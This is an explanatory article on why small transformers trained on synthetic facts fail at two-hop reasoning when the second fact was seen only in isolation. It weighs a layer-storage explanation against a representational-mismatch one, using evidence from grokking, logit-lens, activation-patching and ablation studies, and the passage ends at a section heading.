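# Why transformers fail to compose facts they learned only in isolation: the layer-storage explanation and its tests

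## The two-hop task and how researchers look inside the model

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, where the object of the first fact is the subject of the second. For example, answering "In what year was Barack's wife born?" requires knowing that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. A language model can answer this by writing out "Michelle" first. It is harder for the model to output "1964" immediately, in a single pass through the network. Researchers call this implicit reasoning, and language models are surprisingly poor at it. They often answer both of the simple questions correctly but get the combined one wrong.

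Commercial models are hard to use for finding out why, because nobody outside the company knows which facts, and which combinations of facts, the training data contained. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch on made-up facts. Most use a set-up from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that a transformer learns to chain facts if it trains for long enough, but fails on facts that appeared in training only on their own. It argues that the model stores such a fact in the lower part of the network, while the second step of the chain takes place in the upper part, where there is no copy. A rival explanation is that the model can access the fact, but the intermediate result (Michelle) has the wrong form for looking it up.

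### The task and the network

An atomic fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michelle, born in, 1964). Many such triples together form a graph, with entities as points and relations as labelled arrows. The rule that the model has to learn is the same for every pair of facts that meet in the middle:

for all entities h, b, t and all relations r₁, r₂: (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

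Here h is the head entity (Barack), b is the bridge entity (Michelle) and t is the tail (1964). The model receives h, r₁ and r₂, but not b, and has to predict t.

The standard version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and each entity is the subject of 20 facts, for 40,000 facts in all. Every entity and relation has its own token, so an atomic fact is two input tokens with a third to predict, and a two-hop query is three input tokens with a fourth to predict. The objects are random, so the model can't infer a fact from anything else about the entity and has to memorize it.

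The network is usually a decoder-only transformer in the style of GPT-2 with eight layers. At each token position it holds a vector of 768 numbers, called the hidden state, which starts as the token's learned embedding. Each layer updates this vector and passes it to the next layer. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

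Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at r₁ depends only on h and r₁. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that this state is the same vector whether the input is the atomic fact (h, r₁) or the two-hop query (h, r₁, r₂). The first hop of a two-hop query is therefore the same computation the model uses to recall a single fact.

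The second hop is different. When the model recalls (Michelle, born in, 1964) as a single fact, Michelle is an input token. In the two-hop query, Michelle exists only as a hidden state at the r₁ position, after some layers have computed the first hop. In the main experiments this happens by about layer 5 of 8, so layer 6 is the first in which the r₂ position can pick up the result. The rest of the discussion calls the layers before this point the lower layers and those after it the upper layers, where the second lookup has to happen.

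This matters because each layer has its own weights, and training stores facts in weights. A layer passes its hidden states to the next layer, but it cannot use another layer's weights. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has stored John Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono only in its shallow layers, so the deeper layers have no access to it. If the model needs a fact in both shallow and deep layers, it has to store the fact twice, unless those layers share weights.

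### Composed and isolated facts

Wang and colleagues randomly divide the 40,000 facts into two groups. The training data include every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples combine only facts from the larger group, which makes up 95% of the total. Facts in this group are called composed facts. The remaining 5% are isolated facts, which appear in training only on their own. The papers call composed facts in-distribution (ID) and isolated facts out-of-distribution (OOD). These labels can mislead, because the isolated facts are also in the training data and the model recalls them as well as any others.

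A test query then gets two letters, one for each hop, with I for a composed fact and O for an isolated one. Take a graph of six entities (Barack, Craig, Malia, Michelle, 1964 and Chicago) and six facts:

- Composed: (Barack, wife, Michelle), (Craig, sister, Michelle), (Michelle, brother, Craig), (Michelle, born in, 1964)
- Isolated: (Malia, mother, Michelle), (Michelle, home town, Chicago)

Suppose that training includes two chains, (Barack, wife, brother) → Craig and (Craig, sister, born in) → 1964. Four of the chains left over for testing are these:

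| Test query | First hop | Second hop | Answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Barack, wife, born in) | composed | composed | 1964 | II |
| (Malia, mother, born in) | isolated | composed | 1964 | OI |
| (Barack, wife, home town) | composed | isolated | Chicago | IO |
| (Malia, mother, home town) | isolated | isolated | Chicago | OO |

By the same rule, (Malia, mother, brother) is an OI query and (Craig, sister, home town) is an IO query. The II query in the table also tests generalization, because training used Barack's marriage as a first hop and Michelle's birth year as a second hop but never combined them. Standard transformers eventually learn to answer II and OI queries but keep failing IO and OO queries, so the problem is using isolated facts as the second hop.

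The split is over facts, not entities. Of an entity's 20 facts, on average one is isolated, and the other 19 are available for chains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, train on 273,600 two-hop examples, a common number in this literature. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each entity appears as the bridge about 137 times on average, and each relation appears as the second relation nearly 1,400 times. So when the model fails on (Barack, wife, home town), it has already trained on many examples with Michelle as the bridge and many with "home town" as the second relation. Only the use of Michelle's home town as a second hop is new.

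This constrains both explanations. The storage explanation must account for why the upper layers hold 19 of Michelle's facts but not the twentieth, and it can, because only those 19 were ever needed there. The hidden state for Michelle works for her other facts, so the mismatch explanation must place the mismatch between that hidden state and the way the model learned the isolated fact.

Some papers split by entity instead. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, set aside 10% of their 1,000 entities, build the training chains from the other 90%, and test on chains among the held-out ones. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, do something similar in English, with invented biographies of 100,000 people. Their "friend" and "enemy" relations never link held-out people to the rest, so a held-out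 person is never the bridge in a training chain. In both studies, models that had to answer directly scored at or near zero on held-out two-hop questions. In one of Karmim and colleagues' conditions, this happened even though the model recalled 97% of the single facts.

These failures look like the ones above but have more possible causes. The model may lack the second fact in its upper layers, it may never have learned to form a usable intermediate state for an entity it has not handled as a bridge, or both. Every held-out chain in these designs corresponds to an OO query, and there are no OI or IO queries to separate the hops. An entity split is a harder test of generalization, and probably closer to what happens with an obscure person in real text, but it is poorly suited to distinguishing between the two explanations.

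Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, instead draw subjects, bridges and answers from three separate sets of entities. By default, their training data contain no two-hop examples, so every fact is isolated and the model has no examples from which to learn a two-hop procedure that it could apply to new facts.

### Grokking

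In these experiments, a transformer fits its training data long before it can answer new II queries. This delayed generalization is called grokking. In the 2024 experiment, it took around 50 times as many training steps as fitting the data. For most of that time, the model would have seemed unable to do more than memorize its examples.

Any claim that a transformer "cannot" answer some type of query therefore applies only to the amount of training tested. Zhang and colleagues trained their standard model for 3.5 million steps, which took 263 hours on four accelerator chips, and accuracy on IO and OO queries stayed near chance throughout. This is good evidence that the model fails on these queries, but it doesn't rule out success with longer training. Grokking also lets researchers compare copies of the same model saved before and after an ability appears, to see what has changed inside.

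### Reading a hidden state

The simplest tool for such comparisons is the logit lens. A transformer normally produces its output by normalizing the last layer's hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix of token embeddings. The logit lens applies the same operations to a hidden state from further down, as though the network ended there:

pₗ(x) = softmax(Eᵀ · LayerNorm(hₗ))

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, E is the embedding matrix and pₗ(x) is the probability of token x. If Michelle comes out on top at the r₁ position after layer 5, then the hidden state there already lines up with the output "Michelle".

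Being able to decode an entity from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. In the two-hop task, training on the single fact (Barack, wife, Michelle) pushes the model to output Michelle at the r₁ position, and the hidden states at that position are the same whether or not a second relation follows. Michelle must therefore become decodable there by the top layer at the latest, even in a model that cannot do two hops at all. While their model was still memorizing and could not yet answer new two-hop queries, Ye and colleagues could already decode the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases where the first hop was a composed fact. The figure rose only to 98.8% after the model had become able to answer II queries.

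A failure to decode is also inconclusive. The logit lens gives implausible readings on some models, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), partly because a feature can take different forms in different layers. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, which had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the word "Dallas", another decoding method reveals Texas from layer 7 onward, while the logit lens reveals it only from layer 22. Replacing Texas with California at that position made the model answer Sacramento, so the model was using the information.

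### Intervening on the computation

Showing that the model uses a piece of information requires an intervention like that last one. In activation patching, a researcher records a hidden state while the model processes one input, substitutes it for the corresponding hidden state during a run on another input, and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the method has several names, including causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model runs once on each, then again on the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, replacing that hidden state was enough to cause the shift.

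Wang and colleagues use patching to measure how strongly each hidden state influences the answer. They change one token of a query so that the answer changes, then replace a hidden state in the original run with the corresponding state from the altered run. The state's causal strength is the share of queries in which this replacement changes the top prediction.

High causal strength shows that a hidden state affects the output, but not what the state represents. Ye and colleagues therefore apply a stricter criterion. For example, they take the r₁ state from a query that begins (Barack, wife) and insert it into a query about the birth year of Bill's wife, which would otherwise yield 1947. The test succeeds only if the output becomes 1964, Michelle's birth year, because a different change wouldn't show that the later layers treat the inserted state as Michelle and apply "born in" to it. During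 the memorization stage, this almost never worked at any layer or position, even though the logit lens found the bridge entity 92.1% of the time at that stage.

Patching also needs controls. Zhang and colleagues replace the bridge entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact, and count it as a success if the answer stays the same. Because the answer would also stay the same if the model ignored that position, they insert random noise there and check that accuracy falls.

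Failed patches are harder to interpret. With an isolated second hop, a patch may fail even though the inserted state represents Michelle correctly. The upper layers may hold no fact about her home town, or they may hold the fact but be unable to match it to the inserted representation. A failed patch fits the storage and mismatch explanations equally well. It therefore doesn't establish the usual reading, which *PatchLens* also gives, that the relevant information was somewhere else.

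In attention masking, the researcher stops one position from drawing on another in chosen layers and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues block three consecutive layers at a time and slide this window up through the network. In two-hop queries they stop r₂ from attending to r₁, and in single facts they stop the relation from attending to its subject. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that the information has to cross in those layers. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the information may already have crossed in lower layers, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges. Masking can thus show in which layers the model fetches Michelle from the r₁ position, but it does not directly show whether the weights of the upper layers also contain the fact that her home town is Chicago.

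## The 2024 experiment that proposed the storage explanation

Earlier research had found that the gap between knowing two facts and combining them does not shrink as language models get larger. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to find out whether the architecture itself was the obstacle or whether more data and longer training would close the gap. They proposed the storage explanation after examining the model's internal workings.

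### The training run

The main run used the standard graph, with 38,000 composed and 2,000 isolated facts, and an eight-layer transformer with 12 attention heads in each layer. A ratio, written φ, describes the amount of two-hop data:

φ = (number of two-hop training examples) / (number of composed facts)

In the main run φ was 7.2, which gives 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-hop training examples. Each composed fact leads to an entity with about 19 composed facts of its own, so the graph contains roughly 722,000 II chains. Training used a little over a third of them, and the II test queries come from the rest. There are only about 2,000 OO chains, because an isolated fact leads to an entity with one isolated fact on average. Wang and colleagues tested II and OO queries but not the mixed OI and IO ones, which later papers added.

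Only the last token counts toward the loss. A two-hop example therefore penalizes the model for a wrong tail but does not directly reward it for working out the bridge entity first. Commercial language models train on every token, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, warn that findings from answer-only training may not carry over to them. They trained a standard eight-layer transformer both ways. It never correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had not served as a bridge in training. However, it also got fewer than a third of the ordinary test questions right, so it had not learned the task well enough for the low score to be strong evidence.

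In the 2024 run, training accuracy passed 99% on both single facts and two-hop examples after about 14,000 steps. Accuracy on new II queries had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept rising and was close to 100% after about 700,000 steps. OO accuracy stayed at zero for the whole run, which ended at 2 million steps. With 313,600 training examples in batches of 512, one pass through the data takes about 610 steps, so by the end the model had seen each isolated fact more than 3,000 times.

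In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the same paper, Wang, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that they report no error bars and did not re-run the experiments extensively, but say preliminary checks showed little sensitivity to randomness. Other groups have since reproduced the main pattern. Zhang and colleagues found it with the same architecture, and Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found it on a much smaller and denser graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations. Their model's OO accuracy also stayed near zero with the standard training data.

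### Varying the data, the model and the names

Wang and colleagues then varied the ratio φ from 3.6 to 18. A higher ratio made II accuracy rise much sooner, but OO accuracy remained at zero at every ratio. At φ = 18, training includes about 95% of all II chains. That model reached 96.7% on the remaining II queries before it had finished fitting its training data, so the long delay had almost disappeared. If OO queries were merely slower to learn than II queries, one might expect some progress on them at this ratio, but OO accuracy was still zero.

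The size of the graph made little difference. Wang and colleagues kept φ at 9.0 and increased the number of entities from 2,000 to 5,000 and 10,000. The model still took about the same number of passes through the data to go from fitting it to answering new II queries, and OO accuracy stayed at zero. They concluded that whether a model generalizes depends more on the mix of single facts and two-hop examples than on the amount of training data, contrary to earlier accounts of grokking.

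Larger models didn't help with OO queries either. Wang and colleagues compared the eight-layer model with models of 24 and 36 layers, which also had wider hidden states. The larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. These runs are weaker evidence than the main run because their published curves end around 30,000 steps, but they make it less likely that the eight-layer model failed simply because it had too few layers left after the first hop.

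Real names usually take several tokens, some of which different people share. To test the effect of this, Wang and colleagues also gave each entity a first and a last name, with up to 40 entities sharing each first or last name. More sharing delayed success on II queries but never prevented it, and OO accuracy was again zero.

In this check, names were two tokens long, so a model given (Barack, wife) has to output Michelle's first name next. The hidden state at r₁ should therefore contain the first name. The last name isn't needed until one token later, but after grokking, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could recover it perfectly from the r₁ state at layer 5. The probe had become more accurate as II accuracy improved. This suggests that the state had come to identify the whole entity, which a second lookup needs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other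 studies have found that language models often encode later tokens in advance anyway.

### The circuit

To find out how the model answered two-hop queries, Wang and colleagues saved copies of it during training and examined them with causal tracing and the logit lens. They ran these analyses on a model trained at φ = 9.0, using 300 two-hop examples from its training data. The model answers these examples correctly both before and after grokking, so any internal change is a change in how it reaches the same answer.

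They call the route that they found the generalizing circuit. For the query (Barack, wife, born in), it works as follows:

1. At the r₁ position, the lower layers combine "Barack" and "wife", look up Michelle, and leave her in the hidden state at layer 5.
2. At the r₂ position, the lower layers carry "born in" up to layer 5 without yet using it for a lookup.
3. The upper layers bring Michelle and "born in" together at the r₂ position, look up 1964, and produce it as the answer after layer 8.

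The evidence for the first step comes mainly from the logit lens. For each hidden state, Wang and colleagues ranked all tokens by score and took the mean reciprocal rank of the correct one, which is 1 if the correct token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The bridge entity ranked high at (layer 5, r₁) from when the model had fitted its training data onward. As explained above, training on single facts is enough to produce this, so it shows that Michelle is available there but not that the model uses her.

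Causal tracing links that state to the answer. Replacing the state at (layer 5, r₁) with one from a query with a different first relation rarely changed the answer at the start of grokking, but changed it much more often by the end. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had at first mostly memorized its training examples, going straight from the three input tokens to the tail, and gradually came to rely on the bridge entity.

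Similarly, the second relation became much easier to read from the state at (layer 5, r₂) during grokking. After grokking, changing the head entity or the first relation no longer affected what the logit lens found there. As far as this method can detect, the state there contains no information about Barack or his wife. The r₁ position has no access to the second relation, which comes later in the input. So no position has both "Michelle" and "born in" before layer 6, and the model can only look up Michelle's birth year after that. The claim that the second lookup takes place in the upper layers rests more on this reasoning than on any single measurement.

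The published circuit is a simplification. Wang and colleagues started with nine hidden states, one for each of the three positions at layers 0 (the input embedding), 5 and 8. They dropped the layer-8 states at h and r₁, because no information can pass from them to the answer, and the layer-5 state at h, because replacing it had little effect. For the same reason, they removed the connections from h and r₁ to the layer-5 state at r₂. The resulting circuit shows the main flow of information, but it leaves out weaker connections and doesn't show which weights perform each lookup.

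Zhang and colleagues found the same boundary in their own model. After layer 5, the second relation becomes less prominent at the r₂ position and the final answer becomes more prominent. The boundary moved early in the memorization stage and then stayed in place.

Researchers disagree more about what grokking adds. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that a model does not acquire a new way of reasoning during grokking. In their experiments, the route for composed facts was in place early, and longer training only brought more facts into it. However, their models share weights between layers, so their results don't overturn the tracing results from a standard transformer.

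### Counting the stored facts

Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorizing to the circuit with a theory from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. It starts from the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the model can fit the same data in two ways. One is quick to learn, while the other takes longer but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. The model will learn the quick one first. Once it has fitted the data, it can still reduce the loss by switching to the other, and if only that one works on new examples, test accuracy rises late.

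The theory also implies that a network that has grokked should return to memorizing if that becomes the more efficient solution. Memorizing becomes more efficient as the dataset shrinks, so Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked and trained them further on much less data. As predicted, the networks went back to memorizing and did poorly on new examples.

The efficiency of each solution in a two-hop model is hard to measure, so Wang and colleagues count stored items instead. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorizes everything stores 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 313,600 items. The circuit needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers, plus an upper-layer copy of each fact that training uses as a second hop, which adds at most 38,000. The total is at most 78,000 items, about a quarter of what memorizing requires.

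This explanation fits the effects of varying the data. A higher ratio adds many items to memorize but hardly any that the circuit has to store, so the circuit's advantage grows and the model switches to it sooner. A larger graph with the same ratio increases both totals proportionally, so the circuit's relative advantage stays the same. The theory also predicts faster grokking with stronger weight decay, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by training with weight decay of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

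The storage explanation follows from the same count. For example, the model must store the isolated fact (Michelle, home town, Chicago) in its lower layers to answer the single question about Michelle's home town. A copy in the upper layers would help only if some training example used the fact as a second hop, and none does. Because the model already recalls the fact, the copy would barely reduce the prediction error, while the larger weights would increase the penalty on weight size. The same holds for all 2,000 isolated facts, so training does not favor storing them in the upper layers. Those layers therefore lack the second fact needed to answer an OO query.

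On this account, what matters is whether a fact has actually served as a second hop, and a few composed facts never do. The paper does not calculate how many, but a rough estimate is easy to make. At φ = 7.2, there are 7.2 two-hop examples per composed fact, so each such fact is the second hop in 7.2 examples on average. Because training draws the examples at random, the chance that a given fact is never the second hop is about e^−7.2, or 0.07%. That comes to some 28 of the 38,000 facts. The same estimate for other ratios gives:

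| Ratio φ | Two-hop training examples | Items stored by memorizing | Items stored by the circuit (at most) | Composed facts never used as a second hop (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 1,040 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 28 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 5 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 | fewer than 1 |

At φ = 7.2 there are too few of these facts to visibly affect II accuracy, so near-perfect scores are consistent with the storage explanation. At φ = 3.6 they would be the second hop in about 2.7% of II test queries. The storage explanation predicts that the model would keep failing on those queries however long it was trained, even though they count as II. The paper does not report accuracy on them separately. The mismatch explanation could predict the same failures, since the upper layers would never have been trained on these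 facts with a hidden state as the subject.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested whether models store facts twice by measuring how much information they can hold. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer stores up to about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If two-hop questions require two copies of each fact, a model of the same size should handle only about half as many facts. Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about up to 250,000 invented people. They then calculated how much information each model held if it had memorized every answer separately, stored each fact twice, or stored each fact once. The assumption that models stored each fact twice fit the 2-bit limit best. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results instead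 suggested that they stored each fact once.

This gives the count some support, but it has weaknesses that Johnston and colleagues point out. The comparison relies on the 2-bit limit, and their models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on simple questions. Probes they trained to find the bridge entity in the hidden states did no better on models that seemed to combine facts than on models that seemed to memorize answers. The measurement also concerns whether models keep two copies of facts that they use in both hops. It doesn't show that isolated facts lack the second copy.

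Johnston and colleagues also showed that a model may never learn the solution that needs less capacity. When they reduced the number of relations between people from 17 to 4, small models memorized the two-hop answers one by one, barely learned the single facts, and answered no held-out questions correctly. The researchers suspect that these models had filled their limited capacity with memorized answers and could not free up space without first getting worse.

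The 2024 model had ample room to store 2,000 more facts. Its eight layers contain about 57 million weights, which could hold roughly 100 million bits at 1.6 to 2 bits per weight. Picking one entity out of 2,000 takes 11 bits, so all 313,600 items together need less than 4 million bits. So if the upper layers lack those 2,000 facts, it is because training did not put them there.

### The comparison task

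Wang and colleagues supported this explanation with a second task, in which the model compares two entities. Each of 1,000 entities has 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. Given an attribute and two entities, the model has to say whether the first entity's value is lower, equal or higher, for example "younger" for age. Training again includes every individual fact, but its comparisons use only the composed facts, which make up 90% of the total. Each question also requires two stored facts, and the model again learned the task only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded when both facts were isolated.

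The comparison circuit differs as the storage explanation would suggest. Neither fact depends on the other, so the model looks up both values in the lower layers, each at the position of its own entity. The upper layers only compare the values and choose a label, which requires no facts about particular entities. A single copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, whether or not the fact appeared in a comparison during training. The model's success at comparison rules out the idea that transformers cannot reason with isolated facts at all. It does not distinguish the storage explanation from the mismatch explanation, since both predict success when the model never has to look up a fact about an entity it has just inferred.

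### Measurement and inference

The strongest evidence about where OO queries fail is in a footnote. Wang and colleagues checked the hidden states for these queries and found that layer 5 encoded the bridge entity at r₁ and the second relation at r₂, just as it does for II queries. For (Malia, mother, home town), the model thus retrieves Michelle and retains "home town" but fails to produce Chicago. The failure comes after the first hop, and because that hop is itself an isolated fact, the check also shows that the lower layers can retrieve isolated facts.

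This part of the argument still has a gap, because a state can decode as Michelle and still differ from the states that the upper layers learned to use. Both hops of an OO query are isolated, so the failure could come from the second fact or from a subtle flaw in the bridge entity's state after the first hop. Testing the hops separately, as later studies did, can show which.

Wang and colleagues deduced, rather than measured, that the isolated facts are "simply not stored in the upper layers." The deduction rests on three premises. The first, that the second lookup happens in the upper layers, is well supported by the tracing, although the traced queries all used composed facts. The second, that the upper layers cannot use the weights of the lower ones, is true of any standard transformer. Consistent with this, a version of the model with shared weights did learn to answer OO queries. The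 third is that training does not store a fact in layers where storing it would not reduce the loss.

That last premise is plausible but the least secure. When the model trains on (Michelle, home town, Chicago), the prediction passes through all eight layers, so training can adjust the weights in any of them. The upper layers might therefore hold a version of the fact that works when "Michelle" is an input token but not when a hidden state at r₁ represents her. In that case, the mismatch explanation would be correct. OO accuracy would be zero under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them.

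Later papers have drawn both conclusions from this experiment. Zhang and Chen cite it for the claim that the second hop needs its own copy of each fact. He et al. cite it for a "representational mismatch", in which the deeper layers contain the parameters for the second hop but have not learned to use the bridge entity in the form the earlier layers produce.

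## Testing the first and second hop separately

The 2024 experiment tested isolated facts only in OO queries, where both facts are isolated, so it couldn't show which hop fails. Queries with only one isolated fact can separate the two hops. If the first hop is the problem, the model should fail on OI queries such as (Malia, mother, born in), where the first fact is isolated, but answer IO queries such as (Barack, wife, home town), where the second is. If the second hop is the problem, the reverse should happen.

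The storage explanation predicts that transformers will succeed on OI queries and fail on IO queries, because only the second hop depends on facts stored in the upper layers.

### Three phases of learning

Ye and colleagues tested all four types, with 3,000 queries of each, using the standard graph and the eight-layer model. They trained the model for up to three weeks and saw three phases. At first it memorized its training data and answered hardly any new queries. It then learned to answer II queries, as in the 2024 experiment, and later, more slowly, OI queries. It never learned to answer IO or OO queries. Zhang and colleagues later found the same asymmetry, although their model improved only partly on OI queries. A transformer can therefore use an isolated fact in a chain if that fact comes first.

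The same thing happened with chains of three facts, which Ye and colleagues tested on a smaller graph with 1,000 entities and 100 relations, where a fifth of the facts were isolated. Seven of the eight types of three-hop query contain at least one isolated fact. Of those seven, the model improved noticeably only on the type where just the first fact was isolated. An isolated fact in the middle caused failure even when the last fact was composed. The storage explanation also covers this case, since every hop after the first has to happen in higher layers than the one before.

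### Removing facts from the second-hop role

A composed fact appears in training on its own and in about 14 two-hop examples, half as the first hop and half as the second. An isolated fact appears only on its own. The model might therefore fail on IO queries because it was trained too little on isolated facts in general, rather than because it never saw them as second hops.

Ye and colleagues ruled this out with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the training. They picked a set of composed facts and deleted every training chain that used one of them as the second hop, but left the facts in the data as first hops.

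If one of these facts is (Michelle, brother, Craig), training can no longer include (Barack, wife, brother) or any other chain that uses this fact as its second hop. It can still include (Michelle, brother, sister), which uses the fact as its first hop. After training, the model failed on the test queries that needed one of the chosen facts as a second hop. It did as well as before on everything else, including queries that used the same facts as first hops.

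The failed queries are II queries by the usual labels, because both of their facts appeared in training chains. The storage explanation predicts that they fail. The ablation deliberately creates composed facts that never appear as the second hop in training. A few such facts also occur by chance in the standard data, and the explanation predicts the same failure for queries that use them as the second hop.

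The first version of this experiment trained the model only on two-hop examples, so it did not show whether the model would have succeeded if it had also learned the single fact directly. Ye and colleagues repeated the ablation with the full training data, and the model failed on the same queries.

They conclude that the second hop requires a "query-level training match", meaning that to answer (Barack, wife, brother), the model must have seen chains in training that end with Michelle's brother. Those chains can have any first hop, so the model doesn't need to have seen (Barack, wife, brother) itself.

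The ablation is the clearest evidence that transformers fail to compose facts because they weren't trained to use those facts as the second hop. It doesn't show what such training changes in the network, because the mismatch explanation predicts the same failures as the layer-storage explanation.

Ye and colleagues also looked at how often a fact serves as a second hop. The number varies by chance around the average of 7.2. By a rough estimate, about 7% of composed facts serve as a second hop three times or fewer, and about 6% do so twelve times or more. Partway through learning, the model was more accurate on queries whose second hop had appeared more often in that role. (The paper's text and its figure disagree about whether these were II or OI queries, but in both types the second hop is a composed fact.)

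This fits the storage explanation, because an upper-layer copy of a frequently used fact reduces the training loss more, so training should store it sooner. However, the comparison isn't controlled. A fact about Michelle can be a second hop only if another fact leads to Michelle, so the facts used most often as second hops tend to be about entities that many other facts point to. The model has seen those entities more often as bridges, and it may simply have formed better hidden states for them.

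### Learning to compose without single facts

Another of Ye and colleagues' experiments makes it unlikely that the upper-layer copy merely duplicates facts already stored in the lower layers. They trained a model only on two-hop examples, so it never saw (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, born in, 1964) on their own. It still learned to answer new II queries.

This is possible because the two-hop examples overlap. In the training data, (Barack, wife) and (Craig, sister) lead to the same answer when followed by "born in", and also when followed by "brother". If the model gives both pairs the same hidden state, it doesn't have to store each answer twice. That shared state represents Michelle, although no training example has her name as the answer. The model also learns the step from that state to 1964 from two-hop answers alone.

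The upper layers can thus learn a fact even when there is no single fact to copy. This helps explain why learning that Michelle's home town is Chicago does so little for an IO query, since training does not move facts from the lower layers to the upper ones.

When Ye and colleagues trained the model on the composed facts individually as well as on the two-hop examples, it succeeded on II queries much sooner. They attribute this to the hidden state at r₁, which is the same for the single fact and for the two-hop query. Learning (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Craig, sister, Michelle) pushes both r₁ states toward the output "Michelle". The two states therefore start out closer together, so the model can more easily find a common state for the second hop.

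They tested this by removing some facts from the single-fact data while keeping the two-hop examples that use them as first hops. The model could then answer questions about the removed facts, such as who Barack's wife is, though it had never been asked them in training. This ability appeared at the same time as success on II queries. So two-hop training can teach a model single facts it was never shown on their own, even though single-fact training doesn't teach it to use a fact as a second hop.

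### Why OI success comes late

The storage explanation accounts for the failure on IO queries, but it doesn't explain as well why OI queries take so long to succeed. Once the model can answer II queries, its lower layers can recall that Malia's mother is Michelle, and its upper layers can get from Michelle to 1964. The model seems to have both facts in the layers where it needs them, yet it fails on (Malia, mother, born in) for a long time.

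Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states. About 20 facts lead to each entity, 19 of them composed and one isolated, and each produces its own r₁ state at layer 5. They measured how similar these states are in direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way:

- c_b = the average of the states for bridge entity b that come from composed facts
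- cohesion(b) = the average of cos(h, c_b) over those same states h
- alignment(b) = the average of cos(h′, c_b) over the states h′ for b that come from isolated facts

While the model was memorizing, the states for one entity pointed in scattered directions. As II accuracy rose, the states from composed facts formed a tight cluster. The states from isolated facts joined that cluster later, and OI accuracy rose along with the alignment score.

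Neither score compares the states of different entities, so a rise could mean only that all hidden states were becoming more alike. The patching results make this unlikely, because a state patched from one query into another produced the answer for the bridge entity of the query it came from. Late in training, this also worked for states from isolated facts.

The clustering is also more informative than what the logit lens finds. Ye and colleagues decoded the layer-5 state in two ways. They applied the logit lens directly, and they also inserted the state into a random other query, let the remaining layers run, and decoded the result. These are the shares of cases in which the bridge entity came out on top:

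| Stage of training | Composed first hop, direct | Isolated first hop, direct | Composed first hop, after remaining layers | Isolated first hop, after remaining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 92.1% | 67.7% | 97.1% | 83.7% |
| II queries succeed | 98.8% | 81.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| OI queries succeed | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the middle stage, the state for Malia's mother decodes directly as Michelle 81.3% of the time. The remaining layers turn that state into the output "Michelle" 98.6% of the time, but they can't yet use it to look up Michelle's birth year.

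Ye and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they report no significant gap between composed and isolated first hops at this stage. There is no significant gap after the remaining layers have run, but the figures from direct decoding differ by 17.5 points, and that gap closes by the time OI queries succeed. Direct decoding therefore seems to detect part of what is wrong with these states.

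The failure on OI queries in the middle stage seems to come from a mismatch between the bridge state and the input the upper layers can use, rather than from a missing fact. This is the same kind of problem as in the rival explanation for the second hop. Here, the mismatch goes away with more training.

However, clustering alone isn't enough for success. When Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the composed-fact states clustered early but II accuracy took longer to rise. The three-hop model did the same. They conclude that a model has to learn both to form a consistent state for Michelle and to get from that state to the answer, and that these abilities happen to develop together in the small two-hop model. In the larger model, OI accuracy fluctuated widely and the alignment score closely tracked it. This is good evidence, though still correlational, that alignment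 limits OI accuracy once the model has learned the second hop.

### OI success as a by-product

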